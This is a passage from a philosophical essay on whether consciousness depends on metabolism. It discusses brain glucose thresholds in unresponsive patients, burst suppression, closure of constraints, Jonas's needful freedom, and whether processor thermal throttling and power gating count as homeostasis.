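In a first group of 35 patients, the cutoff that best separated the minimally conscious from the unresponsive was 41% of normal brain metabolism. When Stender and colleagues applied it to a second group, it classified 87% of patients correctly, and the best cutoff for that group was 42%. Across both groups, 62 of the 65 minimally conscious patients were above the cutoff and 38 of the 49 unresponsive patients were below it. Of the 11 unresponsive patients above it, eight had regained consciousness a year later and the other three had died. Stender and colleagues report that metabolism accounted for the present or imminent state of 94% of patients,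 a figure that includes such recoveries.

No single region of the cortex distinguished the groups significantly better than the overall average did. Regional differences reflected particular abilities. For example, minimally conscious patients who could follow spoken commands tended to use more glucose in areas that process sound and language.

The scan is clearly informative about these patients, but 42% may not be "the minimal energetic requirement" for awareness. The statistical method finds the cutoff that best separates two groups, and would find one even if awareness increased smoothly with metabolism. Three patients below the threshold also showed signs of awareness. The percentages vary between studies too. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes an earlier study of 41 patients in which 42% was the average for unresponsive patients,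 not the boundary between the groups.

The diagnoses are uncertain too, because they depend on behaviour. Brain imaging has found signs of residual consciousness in around 40% of patients diagnosed as unresponsive, according to *Whole‐brain glucose metabolic pattern differentiates minimally conscious state from unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*. Some of the 11 unresponsive patients above the threshold may therefore have been misdiagnosed and already aware, as their scans indicated.

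The threshold does not apply to other kinds of unconsciousness either. In non-REM sleep, a healthy person's brain uses glucose at about 77% of its waking rate, which is still more than the brain of the average patient who has recovered from the minimally conscious state uses. Stender and colleagues accept that enough metabolism is necessary but not sufficient for regaining awareness.

### Burst suppression

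In a deeply inactivated brain, an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, may show bursts of strong activity separated by flat stretches. Doctors see this pattern, called burst suppression, under deep anaesthesia, in coma, at very low body temperatures and in some infants with severe epilepsy. Ching, Purdon and colleagues (2012), in *A neurophysiological-metabolic model for burst suppression*, proposed that all these cases have the same cause, a lowered rate of brain metabolism. They simulated a small network of neurons in which ATP production could be turned down. The cycle works as follows:

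1. During a burst, the neurons use ATP faster than they make it.
2. As ATP falls, ATP-sensitive potassium channels open and the neurons stop firing.
3. Silent neurons use less ATP, so the level recovers.
4. The channels close and another burst begins.

A simplified calculation shows why lower ATP production leads to longer silences. Suppose that neurons stop firing when their ATP store has fallen by 30 units and start again when it has refilled. They use 10 units a second during a burst and 1 during a silence. If they make 4 units a second, a burst lasts 30/(10 − 4) = 5 seconds and a silence lasts 30/(4 − 1) = 10 seconds. If production falls to 2 units a second, bursts shorten to just under 4 seconds and silences lengthen to 30. Recordings from eleven patients cooled for heart surgery also showed bursts shortening and silences lengthening.

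This is energy-to-dynamics feedback on the scale of the cortex, but the evidence that it causes burst suppression has so far come mainly from simulation. Shanker, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *Etiology of Burst Suppression EEG Patterns*, write that the metabolic model relies on "unverified underlying assumptions" and needs tests that vary the supply of ATP or glucose. A rival explanation comes from experiments on anaesthetised cats, whose brains responded to touch during burst suppression but not under lighter or deeper anaesthesia. In this explanation, the cortex has become oversensitive, and it recovers after each burst while calcium outside the cells returns to its usual level. Liley and Walsh (2013), in *The Mesoscopic Modeling of Burst Suppression during Anesthesia*, describe the mechanism as unresolved. Related models by Liley do not include ATP and produce similar patterns from a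 slow process that modulates fast brain rhythms.

If the metabolic model is right, the silences in burst suppression may protect the brain. *Protective down-regulated states in the human brain* (Schiff and Brown, 2022) compares burst suppression with brain activity in the painted turtle, which can survive for five months without oxygen in near-freezing conditions. The turtle's brain falls almost silent, with a burst of activity every 30 seconds to two minutes. Schiff and Brown also cite three people who showed burst suppression after cardiac arrest, stayed in a coma for three to six weeks and made excellent recoveries. Their proposal that humans have a similar protective state is still a hypothesis, and attempts to protect surgical patients by inducing burst suppression have had mixed results.

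### Two energetic frameworks

Chen and Zhang use these findings to support the neuroenergetics hypothesis, which builds on the work of the biophysicist Robert Shulman. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Most of the cortex's energy use is tied to signalling between neurons.
2. Signalling sustains functional connectivity, the tendency of activity in different regions to rise and fall together. The most highly connected regions use a lot of energy, so they are especially vulnerable to a shortage.
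3. When the brain's energy balance fails, activity becomes more local and distant regions stop working together.
4. Consciousness requires this cooperation, so it is lost.

The best evidence that energy supply affects unconsciousness comes from mice with a defect in their mitochondria, which make the ATP that powers cells. These mice are extremely sensitive to several anaesthetics. Mice were still unusually sensitive to isoflurane when researchers confined the defect to certain neurons that release glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, but not when they confined it to neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA. This is stronger evidence of causation than a brain scan because the researchers changed the energy supply and then observed the effect. But it may show only that neurons with a weak energy supply are easier to silence.

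The third step is less certain. Metabolism and connectivity fall together in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, but Chen and Zhang acknowledge that it is unknown how a disturbed energy balance would disrupt connectivity. They describe energy as a "predisposition" for consciousness, and think that consciousness also requires specific neural mechanisms.

Pollard-Wright (2026), in *A systems-level energetic framework for conscious processing*, makes a more specific proposal. It concerns how the brain coordinates the production, distribution and use of energy across distant regions, not how much energy it uses in total. Pollard-Wright suggests that this coordination limits large-scale integration, the cooperation between regions that accompanies consciousness. The proposal can be tested by comparing two models:

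N(t) = f[X(t)]

N(t) = f[X(t), E(t)]

Here N is the degree of integration at time t, X represents neural activity, connectivity and other established measures, and E is the pattern of energy states across the brain. If the framework is right, the second model should predict integration better than the first.

Pollard-Wright says there is no direct evidence for this yet. In one experiment that partly supports it, mild metabolic stress stopped groups of neurons from coordinating during fast rhythms, but the experiment did not test coordination across the brain. Even if the second model predicted better, the result could be misleading, because measurements of neural activity are imperfect and E might improve the prediction only by revealing activity that X had missed.

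A more demanding test would disturb the pattern of energy states across the brain while keeping the total supply and regional averages nearly the same. If integration survived, that would be strong evidence against the framework, while a breakdown would make energy look more like an active constraint. Even then, the framework would not explain experience, and Pollard-Wright does not claim that energy generates consciousness or determines its content.

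### Enabling, controlling or constituting consciousness

Energy could relate to consciousness in at least three ways. It could be an enabling condition, which consciousness requires but which is not part of consciousness itself. It could control the level of consciousness. Or certain energetic processes could be part of what consciousness is, as burning is part of what a flame is. This third, constitutive reading is closest to the stronger metabolic views, but the findings from patients fit all three.

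They also fit the possibility that the fall in metabolism is mainly an effect. Stender and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish causation, but they think research on anaesthesia suggests it. Anaesthesia is weak evidence for this, because many anaesthetics act mainly by strengthening inhibition, and neurons that fire less need less fuel. Chen and Zhang attribute most of the reduced metabolism in brain injury to damaged tissue and broken connections, which would reduce activity directly.

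The fall in ATP under isoflurane suggests that supply matters as well, and that production dropped by more than consumption did. If the drug had only reduced demand, ATP should have stayed level or risen. Energy use and activity probably affect each other here, but the fall in ATP does not show that a shortage caused the loss of consciousness.

Several kinds of experiment could help to separate cause from effect:

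- **Timing.** Researchers could record ATP and connectivity while an animal loses consciousness. If connectivity always changed first, the energy change could not be what started the process. If energy changed first, it might be the cause, but a drug could also affect both separately.
- **Adding energy.** Schiff and Brown suggest giving peptides that support ATP production to patients who are slow to wake after severe COVID-19. A controlled trial could show whether a shortage of energy was keeping them unconscious.
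- **Blocking the response to a shortage.** A drug could keep ATP-sensitive channels closed while ATP was low. If the silences of burst suppression disappeared, this would support Ching and colleagues. It would also suggest that the channels' response had stopped the activity before the neurons ran out of power.

In *Energy paradox in REM sleep*, Takahashi, Ikoma and Matsui (2026) gave mice a drug that widens blood vessels. Neuronal ATP rose, but the electrical activity of the cortex did not increase, and one of its rhythms later weakened. This counts against the idea that brain activity simply rises with energy supply. Extra energy may do little when the supply is already adequate, while a shortage could still limit activity.

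The constitutive reading is much harder to test. An ideal experiment would keep all of a person's neural activity the same while changing the energetic process behind it. For example, a hypothetical battery-powered device could move ions across neurons' membranes, so that the neurons fired exactly as before without using ATP for pumping. The person would say and do the same things whether or not their experience had changed, because speech and movement depend on neural activity. Their reports could not show whether it had changed, so the constitutive reading also needs a philosophical argument that the energetic process itself matters.

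The patient studies also cannot test the claim that consciousness requires self-production, because unresponsive patients, sleepers and healthy volunteers all have cells that make and repair their own parts. The differences these studies measure are probably mostly in the energy used for signalling, since signalling takes most of the cortex's energy.

### The same correlation in a chip

Cutting the power to a neuromorphic chip stops its activity, and an event-driven chip draws less power when it is less active. Suppose a chip uses 0.4 watts when idle and 1 watt when it runs a speech-recognition network. Someone with only a power meter could set a threshold at 0.7 watts and tell quite reliably whether the network was running. But 0.7 watts would not be the minimum power needed to recognise speech, because a more efficient chip might run the same network on 0.1 watts. The threshold's reliability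 also would not show that the network's abilities consist partly of electrical power.

The 42% threshold has the same limitation because it is a percentage of the normal metabolic rate in a human cortex and doesn't give a wattage that a chip would need to reach. A chip's low power consumption is therefore no evidence against its being conscious.

Burst suppression looks more distinctive, because a falling energy level interrupts the activity that uses the energy. But an artificial neuron powered by its own capacitor could do the same if it stopped firing at a low voltage and restarted only after recharging. Unlike a living neuron, it would still work after a shortage of any length.

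## The objection that organisms also need an outside supply

A neuron dies without blood, and a neuromorphic chip stops without current. Both depend on energy from elsewhere, and a critic of metabolic views can turn this likeness into an objection:

1. No system can create energy, so anything that keeps working has to take it in from outside.
2. Organisms are no exception. Plants depend on sunlight, and animals eat molecules that other organisms built.
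3. So a chip's reliance on an outside supply cannot distinguish it from an animal.
4. If metabolic views exclude chips for this reason, they exclude animals too.

On this argument, a chip depends on electricity from outside just as an organism depends on food. People in cities have no more control over the farms, lorries and shops that supply their meals than over the electricity grid. Even Boden, who denies that computers metabolise, compares an organism without an energy store to a computer that a power cut can stop.

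The objection succeeds against anyone who argues that chips cannot be conscious because their power comes from outside. Careful defenders of metabolic views don't argue this. In Rosen's model, which Bishop and Nasuto rely on, a closed system can take in both energy and materials. But these defenders need to identify something that organisms do with their supply that chips don't.

### Controlling the supply

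One answer is that an organism controls its energy, while a chip receives it. A shrew finds food, digests it, turns it into ATP and stores some of the surplus as fat. Boden contrasts this kind of collecting, storing and budgeting with a system "freely helping itself to electricity by plug or battery".

This answer fails in the case of a paralysed patient in intensive care who depends on a ventilator and a drip that delivers glucose, fats and amino acids into a vein. The patient does nothing to find, swallow or digest food, or even to breathe, yet may be fully awake and follow everything the doctors say. Consciousness therefore cannot require control over one's energy intake.

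A defender could drop intake and require only control over how energy is converted and stored. The patient's liver still stores sugar, and the pancreas still releases insulin, the hormone that prompts many cells to take sugar up. But a pump can supply insulin too, as it does for many people with diabetes. A laptop also converts mains power to a lower voltage, stores energy in its battery and dims its screen when the charge runs low. The requirement is therefore too strict if it includes intake, because the patient fails it, and too weak if it doesn't, because the laptop meets it.

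Counting the nurses' work as the patient's own way of getting energy would not distinguish the patient from the chip, because the work of the engineers who run the grid could then count as the chip's. The fact that humans normally feed themselves would not distinguish them either, because whether this patient is conscious presumably depends on what is happening in this patient, not on what other people can do.

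### Rebuilding the parts that use the energy

A better answer is that organisms use energy to rebuild the parts that capture and direct it. Matteo Mossio, Maël Montévil and Alvaro Moreno (the Moreno Bergareche who helped define metabolism without naming any chemicals) have developed this idea under the name "closure of constraints".

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) distinguish constraints from processes. A process is a change that transforms things or uses them up, such as a chemical reaction. A constraint affects how a process goes but remains unchanged while the process lasts. For example, an enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction that leaves it intact. Enzymes wear out over longer periods, and ribosomes, the cell structures that build proteins, make new ones. The enzyme therefore depends on the ribosomes, which are themselves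 constraints on the process that produces it.

Constraints make a flow of energy useful. An engine's cylinder, for example, lets burning petrol push a piston, whereas in the open the petrol would only give off heat. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman observed that someone has to provide an engine's cylinder, but an organism uses some of the work it does to build and maintain its own constraints.

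Montévil and Mossio call a set of constraints closed if it meets three conditions:

- Each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set.
- At least one other constraint in the set depends on it.
- Nobody could split the set into two sets that are each closed.

A greatly simplified cell might have only ribosomes, enzymes and a membrane. The ribosomes make the enzymes, the enzymes make the membrane, and the membrane holds together the reactions that make new ribosomes. This set is closed even though its food comes from outside. Montévil and Mossio stress that a closed system is not independent, and that it also relies on outside constraints it does nothing to maintain.

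A neuromorphic chip's transistors are also constraints, since each directs current without being used up, but they don't make one another. A chip that learns comes slightly closer to closure, because its weights determine which spikes have an effect and depend on the circuits that adjust them. The dependence is one-way, since those circuits would still exist if every weight were zero.

A system can also affect its own constraints without being closed. Mossio and Bich (2017) give the example of the water cycle, in which rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and evaporation forms new clouds. A river reshapes its bed, but the cycle would continue even if the river didn't do this, and the water does not create the slope that guides it. In a chip, current slowly shifts the metal in the wires, but this only damages them.

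The appeal to closure still holds for the patient. The patient's cells build enzymes and membranes from what the drip delivers, and the heart, blood vessels and bone marrow go on sustaining one another. The ventilator is an outside constraint, because it moves the patient's air but the patient's body does nothing to maintain the ventilator. Boden similarly denies that a pacemaker is alive, even though it may be crucial to its owner, because the body's metabolism did not produce it.

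Closure therefore separates organisms from chips without excluding people on life support. But Montévil and Mossio offer it as an account of biological organisation, not of experience, so a defender of a metabolic view still has to explain why closure matters to consciousness.

### Jonas's needful freedom

Hans Jonas tried to explain this by starting from the dependence the objection points to. His main work on the subject, *The Phenomenon of Life*, appeared in 1966.

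A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same particles, and it does nothing to keep them. An organism constantly exchanges its particles with its surroundings. In a 1991 lecture, published in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (2009), Jonas imagines someone inspecting a body twice, a long time apart. If the body still had all the same particles, a biologist would conclude that it had died soon after the first inspection. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, Jonas describes the identity of a living being as "its own incessant production".

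An organism is free in that it isn't tied to any particular matter, but it must keep exchanging matter to exist. Jonas called this "needful freedom". The word "freedom" may suggest too much, and Marcos (2023) criticises applying it to organisms in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*. But the idea still answers the objection. According to Jonas, an atom would go on existing if the world around it were destroyed, whereas an organism is essentially not self-sufficient. A chip is more like the atom, since its matter stays in place whether or not current flows through it.

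The physicist Adam Frank, in *Why organisms are more than machines*, explains Jonas's idea by describing living systems as stable patterns through which matter and energy pass. A program is also a pattern, and it is free to move from one piece of matter to another, but it doesn't need such an exchange to persist and can sit on a disk for years without one.

A candle flame, however, seems to have both the freedom and the need, since it keeps its form only by taking in new wax and oxygen. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, acknowledge this likeness and cite the reply that flames show no sign of adaptivity. This reply adds adaptivity as a condition to needful freedom, as Di Paolo added it to autopoiesis.

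Jonas also thought that need involves feeling, and Meincke (2023) defends this claim in *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness*. Meincke argues that an organism indifferent to getting what it needed would make no effort to get it, and we could not really say that it had needs. If so, all living things have some experience, however slight. Evan Thompson objects that an organism might respond to what is good or bad for it without feeling anything. Meincke replies that this reverses Jonas's view, in which things can be good or bad only for a being that feels.

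The reply protects Jonas's position but weakens the argument from metabolism. Biologists can observe that a bacterium exchanges matter and would die if it stopped. But if having needs also requires feeling, these observations can't show that the bacterium has needs, because whether it feels anything is the point in dispute. If having needs requires only that the bacterium would die without this exchange, Thompson's objection stands.

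The philosopher Renaud Barbaras makes the related criticism that Jonas projects human inner life onto a chemical process. Hverven and Netland answer that we encounter other living things as purposive from the start, rather than first observing bare chemistry and then inferring a purpose. That is often true, but people also respond this way to things that aren't alive. As Seth points out, we attribute emotions more readily to things with faces. Our idea of life may come from such encounters, but they are not reliable evidence of experience.

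### Cases that separate getting energy from making parts

Self-provisioning usually goes together with self-production. The patient shows that the two can come apart, and other cases separate them in different ways.

| Case | Does its own activity obtain its energy? | Does it make and repair its own parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetus | Only in part | Yes |
| Gut parasite | Only in part | Yes |
| Patient on a drip and ventilator | No | Yes |
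| Isolated brain on a pump | No | Its cells do |
| Brain organoid | No | Its cells do |
| Software agent that pays its bills | Yes | No |
| Neuromorphic chip on mains power | No | No |

A fetus relies on its mother to eat and breathe for it, though the placenta grows largely from the fetus's own cells and the fetal heart pumps blood through it. A tapeworm has no mouth or gut and absorbs food that its host has already digested, so it depends on the host's intestine much as a chip depends on a wall socket. But the fetus and the tapeworm both build their own bodies from what they receive, so dependence on another organism does not prevent self-production.

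Suppose surgeons could keep a human brain alive outside its body by pumping warm, oxygenated blood through it. The brain would depend on life support even more than the patient does. If its activity were the same as before, it would be hard to deny that it might still be conscious, though it could not tell anyone. The brain could not maintain itself as a whole animal does, but its cells would still replace their own molecules.

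A brain organoid is a small cluster of brain cells grown from stem cells in a dish. Its cells also take in nutrients and rebuild themselves, while people keep them warm and change the fluid. Seth thinks engineered living systems of this kind come closest to artificial systems that produce themselves, but people have so far only modified cells, not made them from scratch. If self-production by cells is the relevant condition, an organoid meets it as fully as an isolated brain does. This doesn't show that the organoid is conscious, because it may lack the right structure or activity. But anyone who wants to rule out its consciousness needs a reason other than its energy supply.

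Unlike the patient, the software agent would obtain energy through its own activity if it sold its services and spent the income on electricity and computing time. A shrew does this, Grey Walter's tortoises were meant to, and a robot that digested food would too. If self-provisioning were what mattered, the agent would be a better candidate for consciousness than the patient.

Froese and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy that capture this contrast. A system has behavioural autonomy if it deals with its environment in a stable or flexible way, even if a designer determined what it is. It has constitutive autonomy if it brings about its own existence as a distinct thing. The agent has only behavioural autonomy. In a review of Hans Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life*, Di Paolo makes a similar point about goal-seeking machines, whose purposes don't feed back into what the machines are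 made of. Di Paolo leaves open whether an artificial system could have purposes of its own without a metabolism.

If the agent runs out of money, the hosting company may suspend it, but its files remain and could run again years later. The company could instead delete the files of customers who don't pay. The agent's existence would then depend on its earnings, and some people would say that it had something at stake, but it would not be precarious in Di Paolo's sense. Similarly, a painting would not become precarious if a museum planned to burn it for attracting too few visitors. The painting would last if people left it alone, whereas an organism that stops its own upkeep falls apart without anyone destroying it.

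### The price of giving up self-provisioning

If self-provisioning isn't necessary, a metabolic view must rely on self-production. This answers the objection about outside supply, but it weakens the usual explanation of why metabolism should matter to experience.

On that explanation, things matter to an animal because it has to deal with the world to stay alive. Jonas describes an organism as turning outward to get what it needs. But the patient's perceptions do nothing to keep the drip running. Someone could reply that the patient developed the capacity to feel during years of eating, breathing and avoiding harm. Feeling would then depend on a history of keeping oneself alive, and a fetus has very little such history. If a fetus can feel anything late in pregnancy, that history isn't necessary either.

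Defenders of the metabolic view must also specify which system has to produce itself. The patient's body as a whole still does, but machines can take over the work of the lungs, the kidneys and even the heart while a person remains awake. Each replacement removes part of the network of organs that sustain one another, yet consciousness doesn't seem to fade with each one. The isolated brain retains almost nothing of that network. Defenders who think this brain could be conscious must therefore require only that cells, or perhaps brain tissue, produce themselves.

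Every living brain has cells, so they are a safe place to locate self-production, but it is hard to connect what a cell needs with what a person feels. Montévil and Mossio argue that a cell's closure is largely separate from the organism's, because one cell usually contributes too little to act as a constraint on the whole. A neuron's self-maintenance might then be as separate from a person's experience as a liver cell's is. Seth resists this separation by citing Chintaluri and Vogels's theory of protective spikes, which would tie a neuron's upkeep directly to brain activity but remains unconfirmed.

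Jonas's account only partly supports the cell-level view. Dheur and Saupe (2018) report in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas* that he held that DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals do not take part in metabolism. If he were right about nerve cells, the cells on which consciousness most directly depends would not produce themselves. But although the body does not replace many of its neurons, they still make new proteins and renew their membranes, so a defender of the cell-level view can reject this part of Jonas's account.

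A critic can also extend the idea of life support from energy to parts. Some people with Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder, lack a working version of an enzyme and receive a manufactured one by infusion, which then works inside their cells. Supplying one enzyme leaves the rest of the body's closure intact. But suppose a future treatment supplied every protein and membrane molecule that neurons needed and put each one in place, so that the neurons fired normally without making anything. If the person would remain conscious, self-production by neurons is no more necessary for consciousness than self-provisioning is.

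A defender of the cell-level view has to say that this person would lose consciousness, or that the cells would still be producing themselves in some weaker sense. Nobody can carry out the experiment, and the person's reports would not settle the question, just as they could not with the hypothetical device that moved ions for neurons. We know that people on life support can be conscious, so the real patient is much stronger evidence against requiring self-provisioning than this imaginary one is against requiring self-production.

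The cell-level view also changes which machines could qualify. A device that used living neurons kept in a mains-powered incubator would meet the condition. A neuromorphic chip that rebuilt its own circuits from raw materials while plugged in might also meet it. An ordinary chip that obtained its own electricity would not.

### A data centre and its staff

A chip doesn't repair itself, but a data centre replaces its failed chips if we count its staff as part of it. Customers pay for computing, and that income funds the technicians who keep the machines running. Someone might therefore argue that the building and its staff together are one self-maintaining system.

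Montévil and Mossio discuss a similar case in which some members of a group hunt and others cook. Each helps keep the others alive, but a hunter's contribution reaches the others' bodies only after further steps, such as cooking. Montévil and Mossio call this indirect dependence and exclude it from closure in the strict sense. A technician's dependence on the chips is even more indirect, because it runs through customers, wages and shops. The technician could also find another job, but the chips can't repair themselves.

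The requirement of direct dependence is open to question. Montévil and Mossio think that complex organisms need such close control over their parts, but they admit that they don't justify this theoretically. They also propose measuring how tightly a system holds together by gradually expanding a boundary around a small region and counting the relations of dependence that each expansion adds. The count rises steeply inside an organism and levels off at its edge. In a data centre, it would rise steeply across each technician's body and hardly at all across the racks of chips, so this measure would identify the technicians as organisms but not the chips.

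A defender of the data centre could widen the boundary to include chip factories, mines, power stations and farms, but this would at most make the economy self-producing, not the chip. At that scale, people and machines do replace most of what wears out. Mossio and Bich have no principled objection to treating ecosystems as closed, so an industrial economy might count as closed too. A chip would be one part of that economy, as a pacemaker is one of the things that keep a person alive, and belonging to a self-producing system would not make it self-producing.

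The argument would be stronger if machines did all the work. Seth notes that a car factory makes cars, not itself, but an automated complex could in principle make its own chips, robots and power equipment. A complex that did this, and would decay if it stopped, could meet the condition of closure without containing any living cells.

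## Thermal throttling, battery management and power gating as self-regulation

Most computers regulate themselves. A laptop slows down when it gets hot, switches off before its battery runs too low, and cuts power to circuits it isn't using. This looks like homeostasis. Ordinary computers don't make their own parts, but Seth allows that a robot could have homeostasis without doing so. If power management counts as homeostasis, a metabolic view that required only homeostasis would make ordinary laptops candidates for consciousness.

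### How processors manage heat, leakage and charge

The power a processor uses for switching, nearly all of which becomes heat, is roughly

P = αCV²f,

where α is the fraction of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. *How to Increase Energy Efficiency with a Single Linux Command* (2025) points out that lowering the voltage saves a lot of power because the voltage is squared. For example, each core of *The SpiNNaker2 chip* can run at 0.8 volts and 300 megahertz or at 0.5 volts and 150 megahertz. According to the formula, the slower setting should take (0.5/0.8)² × (150/300), or about a fifth, of the switching power. The measured power of the cores falls only to a third, partly because the formula leaves out leakage.

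Thermal throttling uses the same adjustment to cool a chip. Intel (2026) describes how it works in one of its current processors:

1. Sensors measure how far the chip is below its maximum temperature, which for Intel's processors is usually between 100 and 110 °C.
2. When the chip reaches the maximum, a control circuit lowers the clock frequency and then the voltage.
3. If the chip is still too hot at its lowest setting, the circuit stops the clock for three quarters of every 32 microseconds.
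4. Once the chip has cooled, the circuit raises the voltage and then the frequency.

Marasini and Zhou (2026), in *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, ran an image-recognition network on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, with its fan disconnected. At full speed, the processor settled just below its limit of 85 °C and throttled 1,823 times in half an hour. When they capped the clock at three quarters of full speed, it never throttled, and it processed only 1.4% fewer images while using 11% less energy per image. But leakage current increases as a chip gets hotter, and it also produces heat. Preliminary tests suggested that in a room at 27 °C or above, slowing the clock would no longer control the temperature.

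A battery-management circuit estimates charge by adding up the current that flows in and out. If a full battery holds 4,000 milliamp-hours and a phone draws 500 milliamps for two hours, 3,000 milliamp-hours remain, or 75%. Small errors accumulate, so the circuit also uses the battery's voltage to correct its estimate. It typically stops charging a lithium-ion cell at about 4.2 volts and disconnects it when the voltage falls to between 2.5 and 3 volts. Going beyond either limit can damage the cell, and overcharging can start a fire.

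Power gating disconnects idle parts of a chip from the power supply, but they take time to restart. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) contrasts it with clock gating, which stops idle circuits from switching but lets them keep leaking current. Researchers have measured the savings from power gating on SpiNNaker2.

| State of SpiNNaker2's 152 cores | Power of the cores |
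|---|---|
| Running a test program at 0.8 volts | 1,227 milliwatts |
| Asleep at 0.8 volts | 544 milliwatts |
| Running a test program at 0.5 volts | 404 milliwatts |
| Asleep at 0.5 volts | 215 milliwatts |
| Disconnected | 60 milliwatts |

In *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019), each core of a neuromorphic test chip could change its own voltage and clock speed in under 100 nanoseconds, which helped reduce the cores' power use by 75%.

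### The case for calling this homeostasis

The best case for treating these mechanisms as self-regulation comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a living organism as one whose "essential variables" stay within physiological limits. Di Paolo (2006) gives body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen intake as examples, and calls behaviour adaptive if it helps keep them within the limits of survival.

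Ashby also expressed survival mathematically. Let S be the set of states in which an organism is alive, and let C be the change that some event produces. The organism survives the event from any of those states if C(S) ⊆ S, meaning that C takes every living state to a living state. This defines survival as a kind of stability, without reference to cells.

A processor with thermal throttling seems to regulate itself. An hour of heavy work might otherwise make it too hot, but the chip keeps its temperature within safe limits by reducing its own activity. Overheating can destroy the hardware. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) notes that the makers of self-driving cars cannot simply disable throttling, partly because doing so would risk heat damage.

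Thermal throttling gives ordinary processors some feedback from energy use to processing speed, because activity produces heat and the processor slows down when it gets too hot. This feedback depends on waste heat, whereas a phone that slows down when its battery is low responds to its store of energy.

Energy efficiency tends to weaken the feedback from heat. A neuromorphic chip that draws a few milliwatts barely warms up, so it has little need to throttle. If consciousness required this feedback, a games console that throttles when it overheats would be a better candidate than an efficient neuromorphic chip.

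Ashby's mathematical condition is also very easy to meet. A marble in a bowl satisfies it for any push too weak to send the marble over the rim. Throttling involves more, because a sensor detects excess heat and a circuit responds. Whether throttling resembles an organism's self-regulation depends on where the limits come from, what staying within them does for the parts, and how the response changes the system's activity.

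### Where the limits come from

Intel sets the maximum temperature at the factory, and users cannot change it, though throttling can be set to begin at a lower temperature. On SpiNNaker2, a core can switch to its faster setting when the number of spikes it receives passes a threshold that the user chooses.

Engineers choose the temperature at which a chip begins throttling, but the temperature at which it suffers damage depends on its materials. Similarly, evolution shaped our normal body temperature of about 37 °C, but chemistry determines the temperature at which our proteins lose their shape.

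During a fever, signals from the immune system cause the brain to raise the body's target temperature, so a person at 38 °C may shiver and feel cold. Intel's factory maximum temperature does not adjust to the chip's circumstances like this. But an engineer could easily write a program that let a chip run hotter during an emergency, so an adjustable target is not enough to distinguish organisms from machines.

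### Protecting parts and sustaining them

The main danger to a processor comes from its own activity, so the surest way to protect it is to switch it off. It then cools to room temperature and stays within its limits without any regulation. If an animal stops breathing, however, its oxygen level leaves the safe range within minutes. Regulation keeps the animal's cells in conditions where they can keep making and repairing their parts, whereas throttling only prevents damage to factory-made parts.

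Some regulation in animals is also purely protective, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, so throttling could reasonably be called a protective form of homeostasis. But throttling doesn't support the making of parts, which regulation must do under metabolic views that require self-production.

Torpor, in which some animals save energy by letting their temperature and metabolism fall, is the closest biological counterpart to power gating. A hummingbird may enter torpor on a cold night and use only a small fraction of its normal energy. Its cells still need ATP to run ion pumps and make repairs, and the bird will die if its reserves run out before it can feed. A core disconnected from its power supply needs no such upkeep and can stay off for years.

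Batteries are a partial exception. A lithium-ion battery slowly loses charge even when idle, and its voltage may eventually fall low enough to damage it. A robot that regularly recharged itself would prevent this damage through its own activity, so its battery would be slightly closer to precariousness than the rest of its body. But charging only delays the battery's decay and does not replace worn-out material.

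### Slower answers and different answers

Throttling usually slows a computer without changing its results. Marasini and Zhou's network gave bit-for-bit identical outputs at every clock speed, and SpiNNaker2 recognised hand gestures with the same accuracy at its low, high and automatic settings. Fatigue has wider effects. A tired hiker may walk more slowly, but may also take a shorter route, lose interest in the view or decide to go home.

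Speed can still affect what a machine does when its surroundings keep changing. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves 0.9 metres between camera images if its computer processes 30 a second, and 1.9 metres if it processes 15. The slower computer may detect an obstacle too late. Engineers can also make heat directly affect a computer's answers. Marasini and Zhou cite a system for the Raspberry Pi that switches to less accurate processing when the computer gets hot.

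Throttling could have larger effects on a neuromorphic chip, because the timing of spikes can carry information. If SpiNNaker2's cores have too much work to finish on time, they can lose synchronization, and the chip may not reproduce its results exactly. Engineers try to avoid this, whereas an animal may benefit from behaving differently when it is exhausted.

Chandaria and colleagues list self-regulation as one possible indicator of consciousness for theories based on living organisms. The system would have to manage its own energy, heat and hardware, and this regulation would have to be part of its information processing. Ordinary throttling does not meet the second condition. For example, an Intel sensor reports how far the chip is below its maximum temperature, which is a simple measure of danger, but an image-recognition program normally does not use this reading.

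### Man and Damasio's feeling machines

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want machines to make much more use of such signals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they argue that an intelligent machine should have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation. They hold that in animals with minds, feelings are the mental expression of the body's state of life and help regulate behaviour. A machine that regulated a vulnerable body might acquire something similar.

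Man and Damasio propose building these machines with soft robotics, which uses flexible materials instead of rigid parts. They cite research on artificial skin that detects and locates damage, and on electronics that heal themselves. Such materials could give a machine detailed information about its body and let it repair itself to a limited extent. Man and Damasio predict that the machines would have equivalents of feelings, work better in varied environments, and help researchers study consciousness.

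Damasio does not think self-regulation is enough for feeling. In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he says that bacteria regulate themselves but are not conscious, because they have no nervous system to represent the state of their bodies. On this view, throttling could be real homeostasis and still involve no feeling.

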